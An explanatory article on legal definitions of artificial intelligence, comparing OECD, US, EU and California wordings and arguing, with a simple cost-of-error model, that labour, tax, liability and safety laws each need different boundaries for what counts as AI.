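# Risks of reusing one legal definition of AI across many areas of law

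## What a legal definition of AI does, and how a few wordings spread

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is a clause that states what "artificial intelligence" or "AI system" means in a particular statute, regulation or treaty. The US Congress enacted its first in 2018. Dozens of governments now have one, and few wrote theirs from scratch. Many drafters took their wording from an earlier law or from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose recommendations are not binding. Lawmakers have since used the same few wordings in texts on military budgets, hiring, deepfakes and civil liability. Borrowing saves effort and keeps legal vocabulary consistent, but a definition that suits one law may be wrong for another, and the borrower depends on wording that others may later amend or reinterpret.

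A *scope definition* decides which things or people a law applies to. It imposes nothing by itself; an *operative provision* attaches a duty, tax, right or penalty to whatever the definition covers. Laws usually also define *companion terms*, such as "high-risk" or "deployer" (the party that uses a system in its own activity), which narrow the scope definition or specify who has the duty.

One section of California's Government Code contains all three. AGORA's *California (2024) AB 2885 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024), an archive copy of an act that amended the section, includes its text. The operative provision requires the state's Department of Technology to make an inventory of the "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use, buy or build. The scope definition covers computational processes whose scores, classifications or recommendations serve "to assist or replace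 human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affect people. The companion term "high-risk" limits the inventory to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for instance on housing, credit or criminal justice. If the Board of Parole Hearings, which is on the section's list of agencies, bought software that gives each prisoner a risk score, and board members read the score before voting, the software would belong in the inventory because it assists a decision. If the definition did not include the word "assist", the same software would fall outside the same inventory duty, because the members still make the decision.

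Drafters rely heavily on companion terms. Garcia, Tursman and colleagues write that these terms "often do the real work" of determining who has obligations and when (web edition of a handbook published in March 2026 by Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute). A very broad scope definition can therefore be harmless in a law with tight companion terms, but may become harmful when another legislature copies it without them.

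A scope definition can be *over-inclusive*, covering things the law has no reason to reach, or *under-inclusive*, missing things it has reason to reach. Paul Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, in the Wayne Law Review, gives an example of each. A definition that covered pocket calculators would be over-inclusive. A law on abusive images that defined AI by generative adversarial networks, a common image-making method in 2018, would have missed the diffusion models that were most common by 2024. Weitzel measures both errors by the power of the system, which suits a law about dangerous models but is too narrow as a general test. An employment law may have good reason to cover a crude formula that decides who gets a job interview, even though the formula has little power in this sense.

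The harm from over-inclusion and under-inclusion also varies by field. Weitzel would accept over-inclusion in a law on autonomous weapons, because developers might otherwise design systems to fall outside the definition. For telemarketing, Weitzel would rather accept under-inclusion, since a few unwanted calls matter less than compliance costs for every maker of mobile apps.

### The main wordings

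The first US statutory definition is section 238(g) of the annual defence law for fiscal year 2019, the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act. It has no single test. The print edition of the Aspen Digital handbook, *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), by Adams, Bogen and colleagues, sets out its five formulations, any one of which is enough:

1. a system that handles tasks in changing, unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or one that learns from experience;
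2. a system that solves tasks calling for "human-like perception, cognition, planning" or similar abilities, physical action included;
3. a system "designed to think or act like a human";
4. "a set of techniques, including machine learning", for approximating a cognitive task;
5. a system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or robot that perceives, plans and acts towards goals.

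Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's chapter on this text, explains that the definition's breadth gave the Department of Defense a common vocabulary, supported a senior official with oversight of all its AI work, and justified requests for money. Over-inclusion did little harm for these purposes, because a programme wrongly classed as AI received attention or funds rather than a fine. Dalton still sees drawbacks in that the text sets no threshold for how much oversight is "significant", and its fourth formulation is loose enough to invite "AI washing", the relabelling of ordinary software to win funding.

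The OECD took a different approach in May 2019, with one sentence about what a system does and a second about its autonomy. Congress followed the first sentence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and its definition is now at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. The OECD revised its wording in November 2023. Some writers call this the 2024 definition because the OECD's revised Recommendation followed in May 2024. Two later texts build on the revision: Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which Weitzel quotes in full, and California's Assembly Bill 2885 (AB 2885). In the table, bold marks departures from the 2019 OECD text.

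| Element | OECD, 2019 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | California, AB 2885 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "**engineered or** machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "**explicit or implicit**" | "**explicit or implicit**" | "**explicit or implicit**" |
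| What it does | can "make" the listed outputs | can "make" them; also **perceives** environments, **abstracts** perceptions into models and uses **model inference** | "**infers**" how to generate outputs | "**infers**" how to generate outputs | can "**infer**" how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | predictions, recommendations, decisions | "**such as**" predictions, **content**, recommendations, decisions | "**such as**" predictions, **content**, recommendations, decisions | **any output; no list** |
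| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | "real or virtual environments" | "**physical** or virtual environments" | "**physical** or virtual environments" | "**physical** or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy and change | "varying levels of autonomy" | **not mentioned** | levels of autonomy "**and adaptiveness** after deployment" vary | "varying levels of autonomy"; "**may exhibit adaptiveness**" | "varies in its level of autonomy" |

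Even specialists lose track of which version a law uses. Christine Custis's chapter in Adams and colleagues lists the AI Act as using the 2019 wording, but the enacted article uses the revised one.

The change from "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit" objectives matters most for AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It is also hard to interpret. Margaret Mitchell, the computer scientist who wrote the handbook's chapter on the revised text, asks what an implicit objective is. It could be the objective function of machine learning, the mathematical expression that training optimises, but developers generally define that explicitly. It could also be a smaller goal that a system sets itself on the way to a stated one, such as getting bread out of the refrigerator when asked for a sandwich.

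The word "infers" is widely used in legal definitions of AI, but its meaning is disputed. Mitchell holds that rule-based programs and the chess computer Deep Blue do not infer in either the everyday or the technical sense, so the wording excludes systems people have long called AI but includes conventional weather forecasting. Rumman Chowdhury, in the same volume by Adams and colleagues, reads nearly identical words in Colorado's 2024 AI act as covering any technique, "whether rule-based, statistical, or driven by machine learning". Weitzel goes further, saying that inference in computer science means applying a model to known information to derive something new. A model can be as small as a chart that converts cups into litres, so on that reading a mercury thermometer infers.

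The EU legislature tried to close this gap in the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory preamble, by adding that inference "transcends basic data processing". Weitzel calls the attempt incoherent, because Alan Turing showed that a very simple machine, given enough steps, can carry out any computation. This rules out a sharp mathematical line between inference and basic data processing, but a court might still be able to draw a rough one. A legislature that copies the word "infers" still takes on the dispute about what it covers, whatever its own law is for.

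Small changes to the listed outputs also affect what a definition covers. The 2019 text lists only predictions, recommendations and decisions, and a chatbot's poem is not obviously any of these. In a chapter on 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) in Adams and colleagues, Nathan Walker argues that the statute can cover generative AI because generation relies on prediction, but he concedes that the missing word "generate" leaves room for the opposite reading. The 2023 revision added "content" and turned the list into examples. California then dropped the list, so any kind of output qualifies.

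California's definition of AI covers "engineered or machine-based" systems so that it doesn't leave out too much, but the word "engineered" can make it cover too much. The state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *AB 2885* (2024), traces "engineered or" to the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defends the phrase as a precaution, because researchers in "organoid intelligence" are trying to compute with living cells and such a system might not be "machine-based". Weitzel points out that a dictionary defines "engineered" as designed and built on scientific principles, which is true of a wristwatch and arguably of a sundial, so only the definition's other elements narrow it.

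Other definitions depend on the part a tool plays in decisions about people. A typical one appears in the California section on the state inventory. Under it, the output of an "automated decision system" must assist or replace human discretion and materially affect someone. The system may derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, so a simple statistical ranking of benefit claimants can qualify whether or not it is AI. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, databases and calculators, among other things. AB 2885 placed its definition of artificial intelligence one paragraph above this one, in the same section, but included no exclusions.

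### How far the reuse goes

Adams and colleagues sort legal definitions of AI into four families. One comes from section 238(g), and legislators most often adopt it unchanged, by reference. A second comes from the OECD text. The third, the automated decision system, goes back to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a proposed federal law. The fourth is "general-purpose AI", a category from the EU AI Act for models with many possible uses. According to the handbook, existing and proposed laws "almost invariably" use one of the four or a variant, and some combine several. The editors also report "striking repetition" of wording in laws with very different goals, with little record of which assumptions were carried over or which companion terms were dropped. They relied on interviews and background conversations with legislative staff and drafters and on close reading of influential texts,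 and did not attempt a count.

The two US statutory definitions were each written for a limited part of the law. Section 238(g) begins "In this section", and the U.S. Code limits the other definition to a chapter about research institutes, advisory committees and federal coordination. Yet President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the second definition for a programme that ranged from safety testing to civil rights and workers' interests. The order also widened the definition's reach by adding the term "AI system", which covered any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly by using AI. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the definition remained in use. Walker counts six executive orders by the two presidents between 2023 and 2025 that use it.

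The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and a 2025 White House budget office memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI also refer to section 238(g), extending its use beyond defence. Walker regards both references as mistakes. Dalton argues more generally that a definition Congress shaped for budgets and organisation has caused problems in regulatory settings that need more precision. However, Dalton names no case and notes that courts have hardly interpreted the text.

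Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern by another method in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, screened 896 academic papers, and traced who had taken definitions from whom. Most regulatory and standards definitions led back to the OECD's texts, which drew on a university textbook for computer science students, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Dalton finds the same book behind the fifth formulation of section 238(g), so the two main American lines of definition share a source.

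Sun and colleagues argue that the convergence has brought some international harmony but has also spread ambiguities. Their main example is the unclear boundary between an AI *model*, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and an AI *system*, usually a model plus the software around it. They found 83 definitions of systems and related terms but only 43 of models. The OECD itself described a model in 2022 as a representation of a system's environment and in 2024 as a core component of the system.

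Weitzel's survey is the broadest, and it suggests that definitions of AI are less uniform than they appear. It covers 100 regulations, statutes, national strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Weitzel found them through news reports, tracking services, law firm alerts, think tanks and searches by country, then coded each word of each definition by hand and grouped the words into themes. Weitzel acknowledges that the sample is not comprehensive. The appendix also includes bills, such as Canada's Bill C-27, although the sample was supposed to contain only enacted or adopted texts.

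Thirty-two of the hundred texts don't define AI. Many of these are declarations and strategies, which can manage without a definition because they impose no duties, but Weitzel counts some binding laws among the 32. Of the 68 texts with a definition, 54 mention autonomy or decision-making, 46 learning or adaptation, 42 the generation of outputs, 36 some likeness to humans, 33 objectives and 31 inference or reasoning. Both OECD versions refer to objectives, so at most 33 of the 68 definitions, about half, can have kept the OECD wording intact. The phrase "almost invariably" is more accurate for American law than for the world as a whole.

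The article reports that a quarter of the jurisdictions have definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator. The methods section gives no tally for this figure, which depends on a literal reading of words such as "machine" and "infers" that a regulator might well reject. Weitzel reads Article 3(1) the same way and concludes that Microsoft Word and the game Minecraft are AI systems, and that only a limit in the recitals excludes a pocket calculator. According to the article, though, the vagueness of "system" is unlikely to matter much under the AI Act outside high-risk systems, because the heavy duties attach to those. If a legislature borrowed Article 3(1) for a tax without the high-risk list, nothing comparable would limit the effect of that vagueness.

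### AB 2885: one definition on purpose

Much reuse happens through habit or haste. California did it deliberately. AB 2885 became law on 28 September 2024, as CalMatters' *AB 2885* (2024) records, and took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. It amended five sections of three codes:

- Business and Professions Code 22675, on the reports that social media companies file about their terms of service, including whether AI flagged an item of content;
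- Education Code 75002, on the California Online Community College;
- Government Code 11546.45.5, on the inventory of automated decision systems, where the definition itself now sits;
- Government Code 11547.5, on a state study of deepfakes;
- Government Code 53083.1, on subsidies for warehouses, whose recipients' job losses to AI local agencies must report if they know of them.

Four of the five define "artificial intelligence" by referring to the definition in section 11546.45.5. Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters also reproduces, would have extended the definition to the state's law on plastic packaging and recycling.

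Legislators had introduced 63 bills and resolutions containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the 2023–2024 session, up from 13 in the previous session. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned that 63 competing definitions could cause "considerable confusion for regulators and innovators". The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that conflicting definitions would open loopholes and leave Californians unprotected. Nobody had registered support for the bill or opposition to it.

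The danger was real but smaller than it looks from the number alone. The analysis quotes only twelve definitions from other bills, and lists twenty-five bills that used the term without defining it. Most of the twelve competing definitions were related. Eight already used some form of the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives", two used the revised "explicit or implicit objectives", and the last two defined AI by its resemblance to human intelligence.

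The committee expected each bill to take the definition "as a starting point" and add language that "appropriately narrows" its own scope. How well the definition fits a later law therefore depends on the terms that law adds. The fit mattered little in the five amended sections, because their operative provisions mostly call for reports, studies and inventories. One of them, the deepfake section, was by its own terms to lapse on 1 January 2025, the day AB 2885 took effect, unless another statute extended it.

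The wording soon spread to laws with greater consequences. In April 2024, the bill that became the state's training-data law still had "human-defined objectives". The late August version, in the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024), uses the AB 2885 wording instead and requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. The California Legislature's *AB 316* later added the same wording to the Civil Code's rules on liability. Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used anything the definition covers may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Both acts copy the definition, whereas the four sections refer to it, so amending the original would not change the text of either act.

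## Why labour, tax, liability and safety law need different boundaries

California's legislature wrote AB 2885's definition into sections that mostly call for reports, and later copied it into a rule on liability for harm. The usual objection to such a move is that a boundary drawn for one purpose will be wrong for another. Critics tend to treat this as obvious, but it rests on three premises:

1. Different areas of law aim at different classes of things.
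2. Covering a thing by mistake and missing one by mistake have different costs, and the ratio between them varies from law to law.
3. The best place for a boundary depends on the class and on that ratio.

If all three hold, a definition that fits one law will misfit most others.

In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, Williams and Winters (2025), two American advocates for tighter regulation, argue for the first premise. They list technologies that people call AI, including companion chatbots, licence-plate readers and spam filters, and compare a single set of rules for all of them to regulating children's bicycles like airliners. Their list sorts systems mainly by what they produce, but the areas of law don't divide that way. A program that scans résumés, for example, can raise questions of employment discrimination, liability and, in the EU, product safety. The premise still holds, because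 it requires only that the classes of systems relevant to each area of law differ, and they can differ even if they overlap a good deal.

California's price-fixing law, AB 325, shows how much the tools a law covers can differ from "AI". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the act covers any technology or method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It could therefore cover a shared spreadsheet of rivals' prices, but it would not cover a neural network that one retailer built from its own sales data for its own use.

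Two cases in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) support the second premise. In 2017 New York's city council created a task force on the city's automated decision systems. One agency objected that the proposed definition might cover spreadsheet formulas, and the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems needed oversight by the end of its eighteen months. A definition limited to complex modern systems would have avoided that dispute, but it would also have excluded the algorithm that UK regulators used to set school exam grades in 2020. That algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, and the outcry over it ended with senior civil servants resigning.

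### A small model of the cost of error

The third premise can be made exact with an illustration. Suppose a drafter must decide whether a definition should cover some borderline system. Let *p* be the chance that the system belongs to the class the law aims at, *a* the cost of wrongly covering it, and *b* the cost of wrongly missing it. Covering the system costs (1 − *p*) × *a* on average, because covering is a mistake only if the system lies outside the class. Leaving it out costs *p* × *b*. Covering is therefore worthwhile when

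*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

| Kind of law | Cost of wrongly covering (*a*) | Cost of wrongly missing (*b*) | Threshold for *p* | A system with *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Cover |
| Tax | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Leave out |
| Subsidy | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | Leave out |

The costs are invented, but there are reasons for their ratios. A needless safety test wastes some money, while an untested dangerous system may injure people. Wrongly collecting a tax is about as serious an error as wrongly failing to collect one. Paying a subsidy to the wrong firm loses public money and encourages others to apply, while wrongly refusing a firm leaves it no worse off than before.

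Suppose all three laws share one definition, which must either cover or exclude the system with *p* = 0.3. If it covers the system, the expected losses are 0.7 for the safety duty, 0.7 for the tax and 2.8 for the subsidy, a total of 4.2. If it excludes the system, they are 2.7, 0.3 and 0.3, a total of 3.3. Separate definitions would cover the system for safety only, with a total expected loss of 1.3, which is 2.0 less than the better shared option. Sharing a definition increases the expected loss only when *p* lies between the lowest and highest thresholds. It adds nothing at *p* = 0.95 or *p* = 0.05, where separate definitions would all have the same result.

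In practice, *p* also differs between laws. For example, a law on biased hiring is almost certainly meant to cover a short statistical formula that ranks job applicants, but California's SB 53 almost certainly is not. According to Pillsbury, SB 53 requires large developers of frontier AI to assess catastrophic risks. Even if each kind of error did the same harm under both laws, they would need different boundaries.

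The main limit on the argument is that operative provisions and companion terms can narrow what a scope definition lets in. In the example, one broad definition could cover everything with *p* above 0.1, while the tax added a test that raised the threshold to 0.5 and the subsidy added one that raised it to 0.8. The total cost would fall to 1.3, the same as with separate definitions. The argument therefore applies only to laws that borrow a definition without narrowing it.

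A companion term such as "high-risk" can narrow the reach of "AI system", but it cannot add anything that "AI system" leaves out. A definition set at 0.8 for the subsidy would therefore be useless for the safety duty, whatever companion terms came with it. A shared definition has to be at least as broad as the most inclusive law that uses it. This agrees with O'Shaughnessy's advice to start with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement or a particular harm requires it.

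A recent veto shows what can happen when a bill uses a broad term without narrowing it. New York's legislature passed, almost unanimously, a bill that would have made generative AI platforms warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, calling it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would also have reached artistic and expressive content never meant to be factual (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, so the objection had interested backers, but it is still a fair description of over-inclusion. "Generative AI" identified the technology well enough, but people use it for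 fiction as well as for facts, and on Hochul's reading the bill did not separate the two.

### Labour: a purpose-built boundary that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law uses its own scope definition rather than a general definition of AI. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes this definition, which lists artificial intelligence, machine learning, statistical modelling and data analytics as techniques a tool may be derived from. The more important condition is that the tool must "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision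 making".

In October 2022, a commenter on the draft rules asked the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from this list (*Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2022). That would have moved the law closer to a definition of AI and made it less likely to cover hiring formulas that can discriminate without using AI.

California's inventory law uses nearly the same formula but requires only that a tool "assists" a decision. The city's law adds the word "substantially", which its rules define strictly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 35 per cent and references 25 per cent, the city's law applies. If the employer swaps the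 weights of the score and the interview, and never lets the score overrule other conclusions, the city's law no longer applies, although the software and the applicants are the same.

The best evidence on how this works comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), for which 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, rates of about 5 and 3 per cent. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist". It may also still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that its lawyers prefer to keep private. The paper's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance".

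Employers have good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. The study puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit might supply the evidence for one. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios between groups' selection rates above 0.8. US practice treats a ratio below that level as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have kept quiet. That is hard to rule out because the law leaves employers to judge for themselves whether it covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the same weakness.

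Official oversight did little to correct this. In December 2025 a New York State Comptroller audit called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city agency had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the agency. This may partly explain why the agency had received few complaints about the law, as its head, Mayuga (2025), told a council committee six months before the audit in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*. Mayuga also conceded that the agency was no expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job.

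The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since changed commissioners. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decision-making among the priorities, and advised them to list their automated hiring tools. If the agency starts from posted audits, however, it will still miss employers that have quietly decided that their tools fall outside the law.

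Local Law 144 complicates the argument against reusing one definition of AI. Its drafters wrote a definition for a single purpose, as opponents of reuse recommend, but it still left a gap in coverage. The gap exists because coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score, which the employer controls and outsiders cannot see. A borrowed definition of AI would not have had this flaw, though on some readings it would not have covered simple formulas at all.

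According to Pillsbury, California's employment regulations of October 2025 define an automated decision system as any tool that assists or replaces human discretion in employment decisions, and they prohibit using one in a way that discriminates. Discrimination was already unlawful, so an employer whose tool falls outside the definition avoids little more than a duty to keep records for four years. For the same reason, the broad definition adds little to employers' obligations.

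Labour law also includes rules that only require employers to report figures, and these need yet another boundary. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they laid off because AI replaced or automated their work. They would also have to report hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI. Three members of the House introduced a bill of the same name in June 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).

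The Senate bill takes its definition of AI from 15 U.S.C. 9401, which Congress wrote to coordinate research. If an insurer closes a claims desk after installing software that applies fixed rules, the clerks have lost their jobs to automation, but whether they have lost them to "artificial intelligence" depends on how one reads the definition's phrase about model inference. The distinction is pointless if the law aims to help displaced workers, but essential if it aims to measure AI's effect on employment, because wrongly counting a case distorts the figures about as much as wrongly missing one. In the terms of the model, a statistical law therefore has a threshold near 0.5, while a law to support the clerks would have a much lower one.

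Since March 2025, New York State's form for mass-layoff notices has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, a broader question that avoids having to define AI. About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that the filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked about adopting AI tools. Perhaps automation caused none of these layoffs. If it did cause some, the problem is that the form asks employers to admit an embarrassing cause, and rewording "AI" would not fix that. The state legislature has since passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require more detailed annual reporting, but its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in August 2026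 (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

Employers may also have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Representative Steven Horsford, the House bill's lead sponsor, accuses companies of using AI "as cover to push workers out". A company might tell investors that AI made the jobs unnecessary but deny this to the labour department.

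### Tax: credits and levies pull the same words in opposite directions

In July 2024, New Jersey enacted the Next New Jersey Program, which makes up to $500 million in tax credits available to AI companies. A company can qualify as an AI business if at least half its employees do AI-related work or at least half its revenue comes from such work. It must also make a large capital investment and create at least 100 jobs. Like the filters described above, the investment and job requirements prevent a company from collecting the credit just by relabelling its product as AI, even if the state reads "AI-related" loosely.

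For a large software company that meets the other conditions, though, the share of AI work determines whether it gets the subsidy. The company therefore has an incentive to count its data analysts as AI staff. Dalton worried about the same relabelling in defence budgets, but the problem there was partly one of labels. With a subsidy, each mistake costs the state revenue, so the definition should be set close to the subsidy's high threshold.

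A tax on AI would reverse the incentive, because companies would gain by keeping their work outside the definition. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate's labour committee proposed a "robot tax" on large corporations, with the proceeds going to workers harmed by automation. This was a policy recommendation, with no statutory wording to define what the tax would cover. If a legislature enacted such a tax using the definition in New Jersey's credit, companies would have reason to reclassify their data analysts as ordinary analysts.

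A legal definition of AI can settle whether a tax on AI applies, but not how much is owed. A company may use the same AI system to draft a few letters or to replace half its staff. The tax has to be based on something measurable, such as payroll saved, revenue from AI services or spending on equipment, and each of these brings its own disputes. South Korea avoided them in 2017 by reducing an existing tax deduction for investment in automation. Such a measure needs a list of eligible equipment, which tax officials already had, but no definition of AI.

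### Liability: the less the label changes, the safer the breadth

O'Shaughnessy suggests that liability rules aimed directly at a harm can sometimes do without a precise definition of AI. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive comes close to testing this. It makes manufacturers pay for death, injury and certain other losses caused by defective products, without proof of fault. Its articles define "product" to include software but do not define AI, and the preamble mentions AI systems only as one kind of software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

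Claims over injuries involving AI are hard to prove, largely because nobody can easily trace how a system reached its output. The directive addresses this without mentioning AI. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The rule applies equally to an opaque neural network and to a million lines of tangled conventional code, so a company can't avoid it by arguing that its software is not AI. The directive's boundaries depend on other distinctions. For example, it excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a business.

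The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, published in 2022, adopted the AI Act's definition of "AI system" by reference. For claims based on fault, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Someone harmed by conventional software would still have faced the full burden of proof, and a defendant could have improved its position by showing that its program did not "infer". The proposal would therefore have used a definition drafted for duties on those who build and use AI systems to determine which victims got help with their evidence.

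The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. That was a political judgment about the whole text, not about the definition it borrowed. The withdrawal left a gap because the two directives did not cover the same losses. Product liability does not compensate the kind of harm a job applicant suffers when a biased program rejects them, for example.

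California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, has a much narrower purpose: it only removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Pillsbury notes that other defences remain, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. If the definition wrongly covered a kitchen timer, the manufacturer would lose only the argument that the timer acted autonomously, which no court would have accepted anyway. Wrongly covering something therefore does almost no harm, so the threshold for *p* is also close to zero and the definition can safely be very broad.

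Another California bill, SB 813, would have used almost the same words for a quite different purpose. As it stood in March 2025, the bill would have created private bodies to certify AI models and applications. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, certification at the time of the injury would have been a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, reproduces the bill's definition of "AI model". It is AB 2885's definition of artificial intelligence without the clause on autonomy, and it does not single out models in the usual sense.

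A company covered by the definition loses a defence under AB 316, but under SB 813 it could have sought immunity through certification. The committee's staff wrote that immunity of this kind weakens the incentive to take care and forces injured people to absorb losses they did not cause. Companies whose ordinary programs fell within the definition could have sought the same immunity, so the harm depended on how strict the certifiers were. The staff's analysis gave little reassurance that they would be strict, since the bill barred the attorney general from modifying a certifier's plan and left each certifier to audit its own independence. The two liability rules, both from the same state, used nearly the same definition, although one called for a threshold near zero and the other for a threshold as high as a subsidy's.

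### Safety: two ways out of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a safety law, defines AI broadly and then filters the systems it covers, mainly through a high-risk category. Some high-risk systems are safety components of products such as machinery or medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment. The Commission can amend that annex without new legislation. O'Shaughnessy argued in 2022, when the law was still a draft, that its risk tiers would combine flexibility with precision only if officials could easily update the lists.

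Providers of systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act benefit if they avoid its high-risk rules. They can claim that the product is not an AI system, or they can accept that it is one but deny that it is high-risk. Article 6(3) allows the second argument by exempting a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment.

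The New York law and the EU Act are both meant to cover programs that rank job applicants, but the ways to avoid them differ. In New York, an employer can avoid the law by giving the program's score less weight. That would not help a provider much in the EU, because the Act always treats a system listed in the annex as high-risk if it profiles people, and ranking applicants on their likely performance is profiling. An EU provider has a better chance with the argument that a simple scoring formula does not "infer" and so is not an AI system. That argument would fail in New York, where a formula from ordinary statistical modelling can qualify.

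When the AI Act's definition wrongly excludes a system, the loss of protection depends on which other laws apply. Software inside a medical device must still meet the medical device rules even if it does not count as AI. No comparable product-safety regime applies to a recruitment formula, which is subject only to general discrimination and data protection law. The consequences of a wrong exclusion therefore vary even within one statute, but the single definition in Article 3(1) has to serve both cases.

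Safety law has no single boundary either. California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk and applies only to large frontier developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If it had used the EU AI Act's definition of AI without a limit on size or capability, a company selling hiring software would have had to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes.

### Which side of the line firms want

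| Law or proposal | Treatment of an AI definition | Side on which firms gain |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Own category of decision tool; AI is one listed technique | Outside |
| US Senate layoff-reporting bill | Borrows 15 U.S.C. 9401 by reference | Outside in official reports; sometimes inside when addressing investors |
| New Jersey tax credit | Tests the share of staff or revenue that is AI-related | Inside |
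| Proposed "robot tax" | No statutory wording | Outside |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Avoids one; covers software as a product | Neither |
| Proposed EU AI Liability Directive | Borrowed the AI Act's by reference | Outside |
| California, AB 316 | Copies AB 2885's | Outside, by a little |
| California, SB 813 (March 2025) | Copies most of AB 2885's, as "AI model" | Inside |
| EU AI Act | Follows the OECD's revised wording | Outside |

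The last column matters because firms usually make the first decision about their own status, and how they make it depends on what they stand to gain. A company that wants a tax credit or a certificate has to apply, so an official who can refuse a doubtful claim to be "AI" at least sees it. A company that wants to avoid a duty can simply do nothing. The regulator then has to find the company before it can dispute the classification, and New York's regulator mostly did not look for such companies.

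A vague definition will therefore come to cover more in a subsidy and less in a duty, even if the words are identical. The model above assumes that a drafter knows *p* and that firms don't respond to where the line falls. When firms do respond, shared wording makes the thresholds for the subsidy and the safety duty harder to reach, because each group of firms pushes for a reading that moves the definition away from the threshold the relevant law needs.

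Better procedure can correct some of this under any definition. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires a provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption to write down its reasons before putting the system on the market, and to show them to the authorities on request. An employer in New York that decides its tool does not "substantially assist" has no such duty. But the EU rule binds only providers that accept that they have an AI system covered by the annex, so a provider that reads Article 3(1) narrowly enough to exclude its product never has to explain why.

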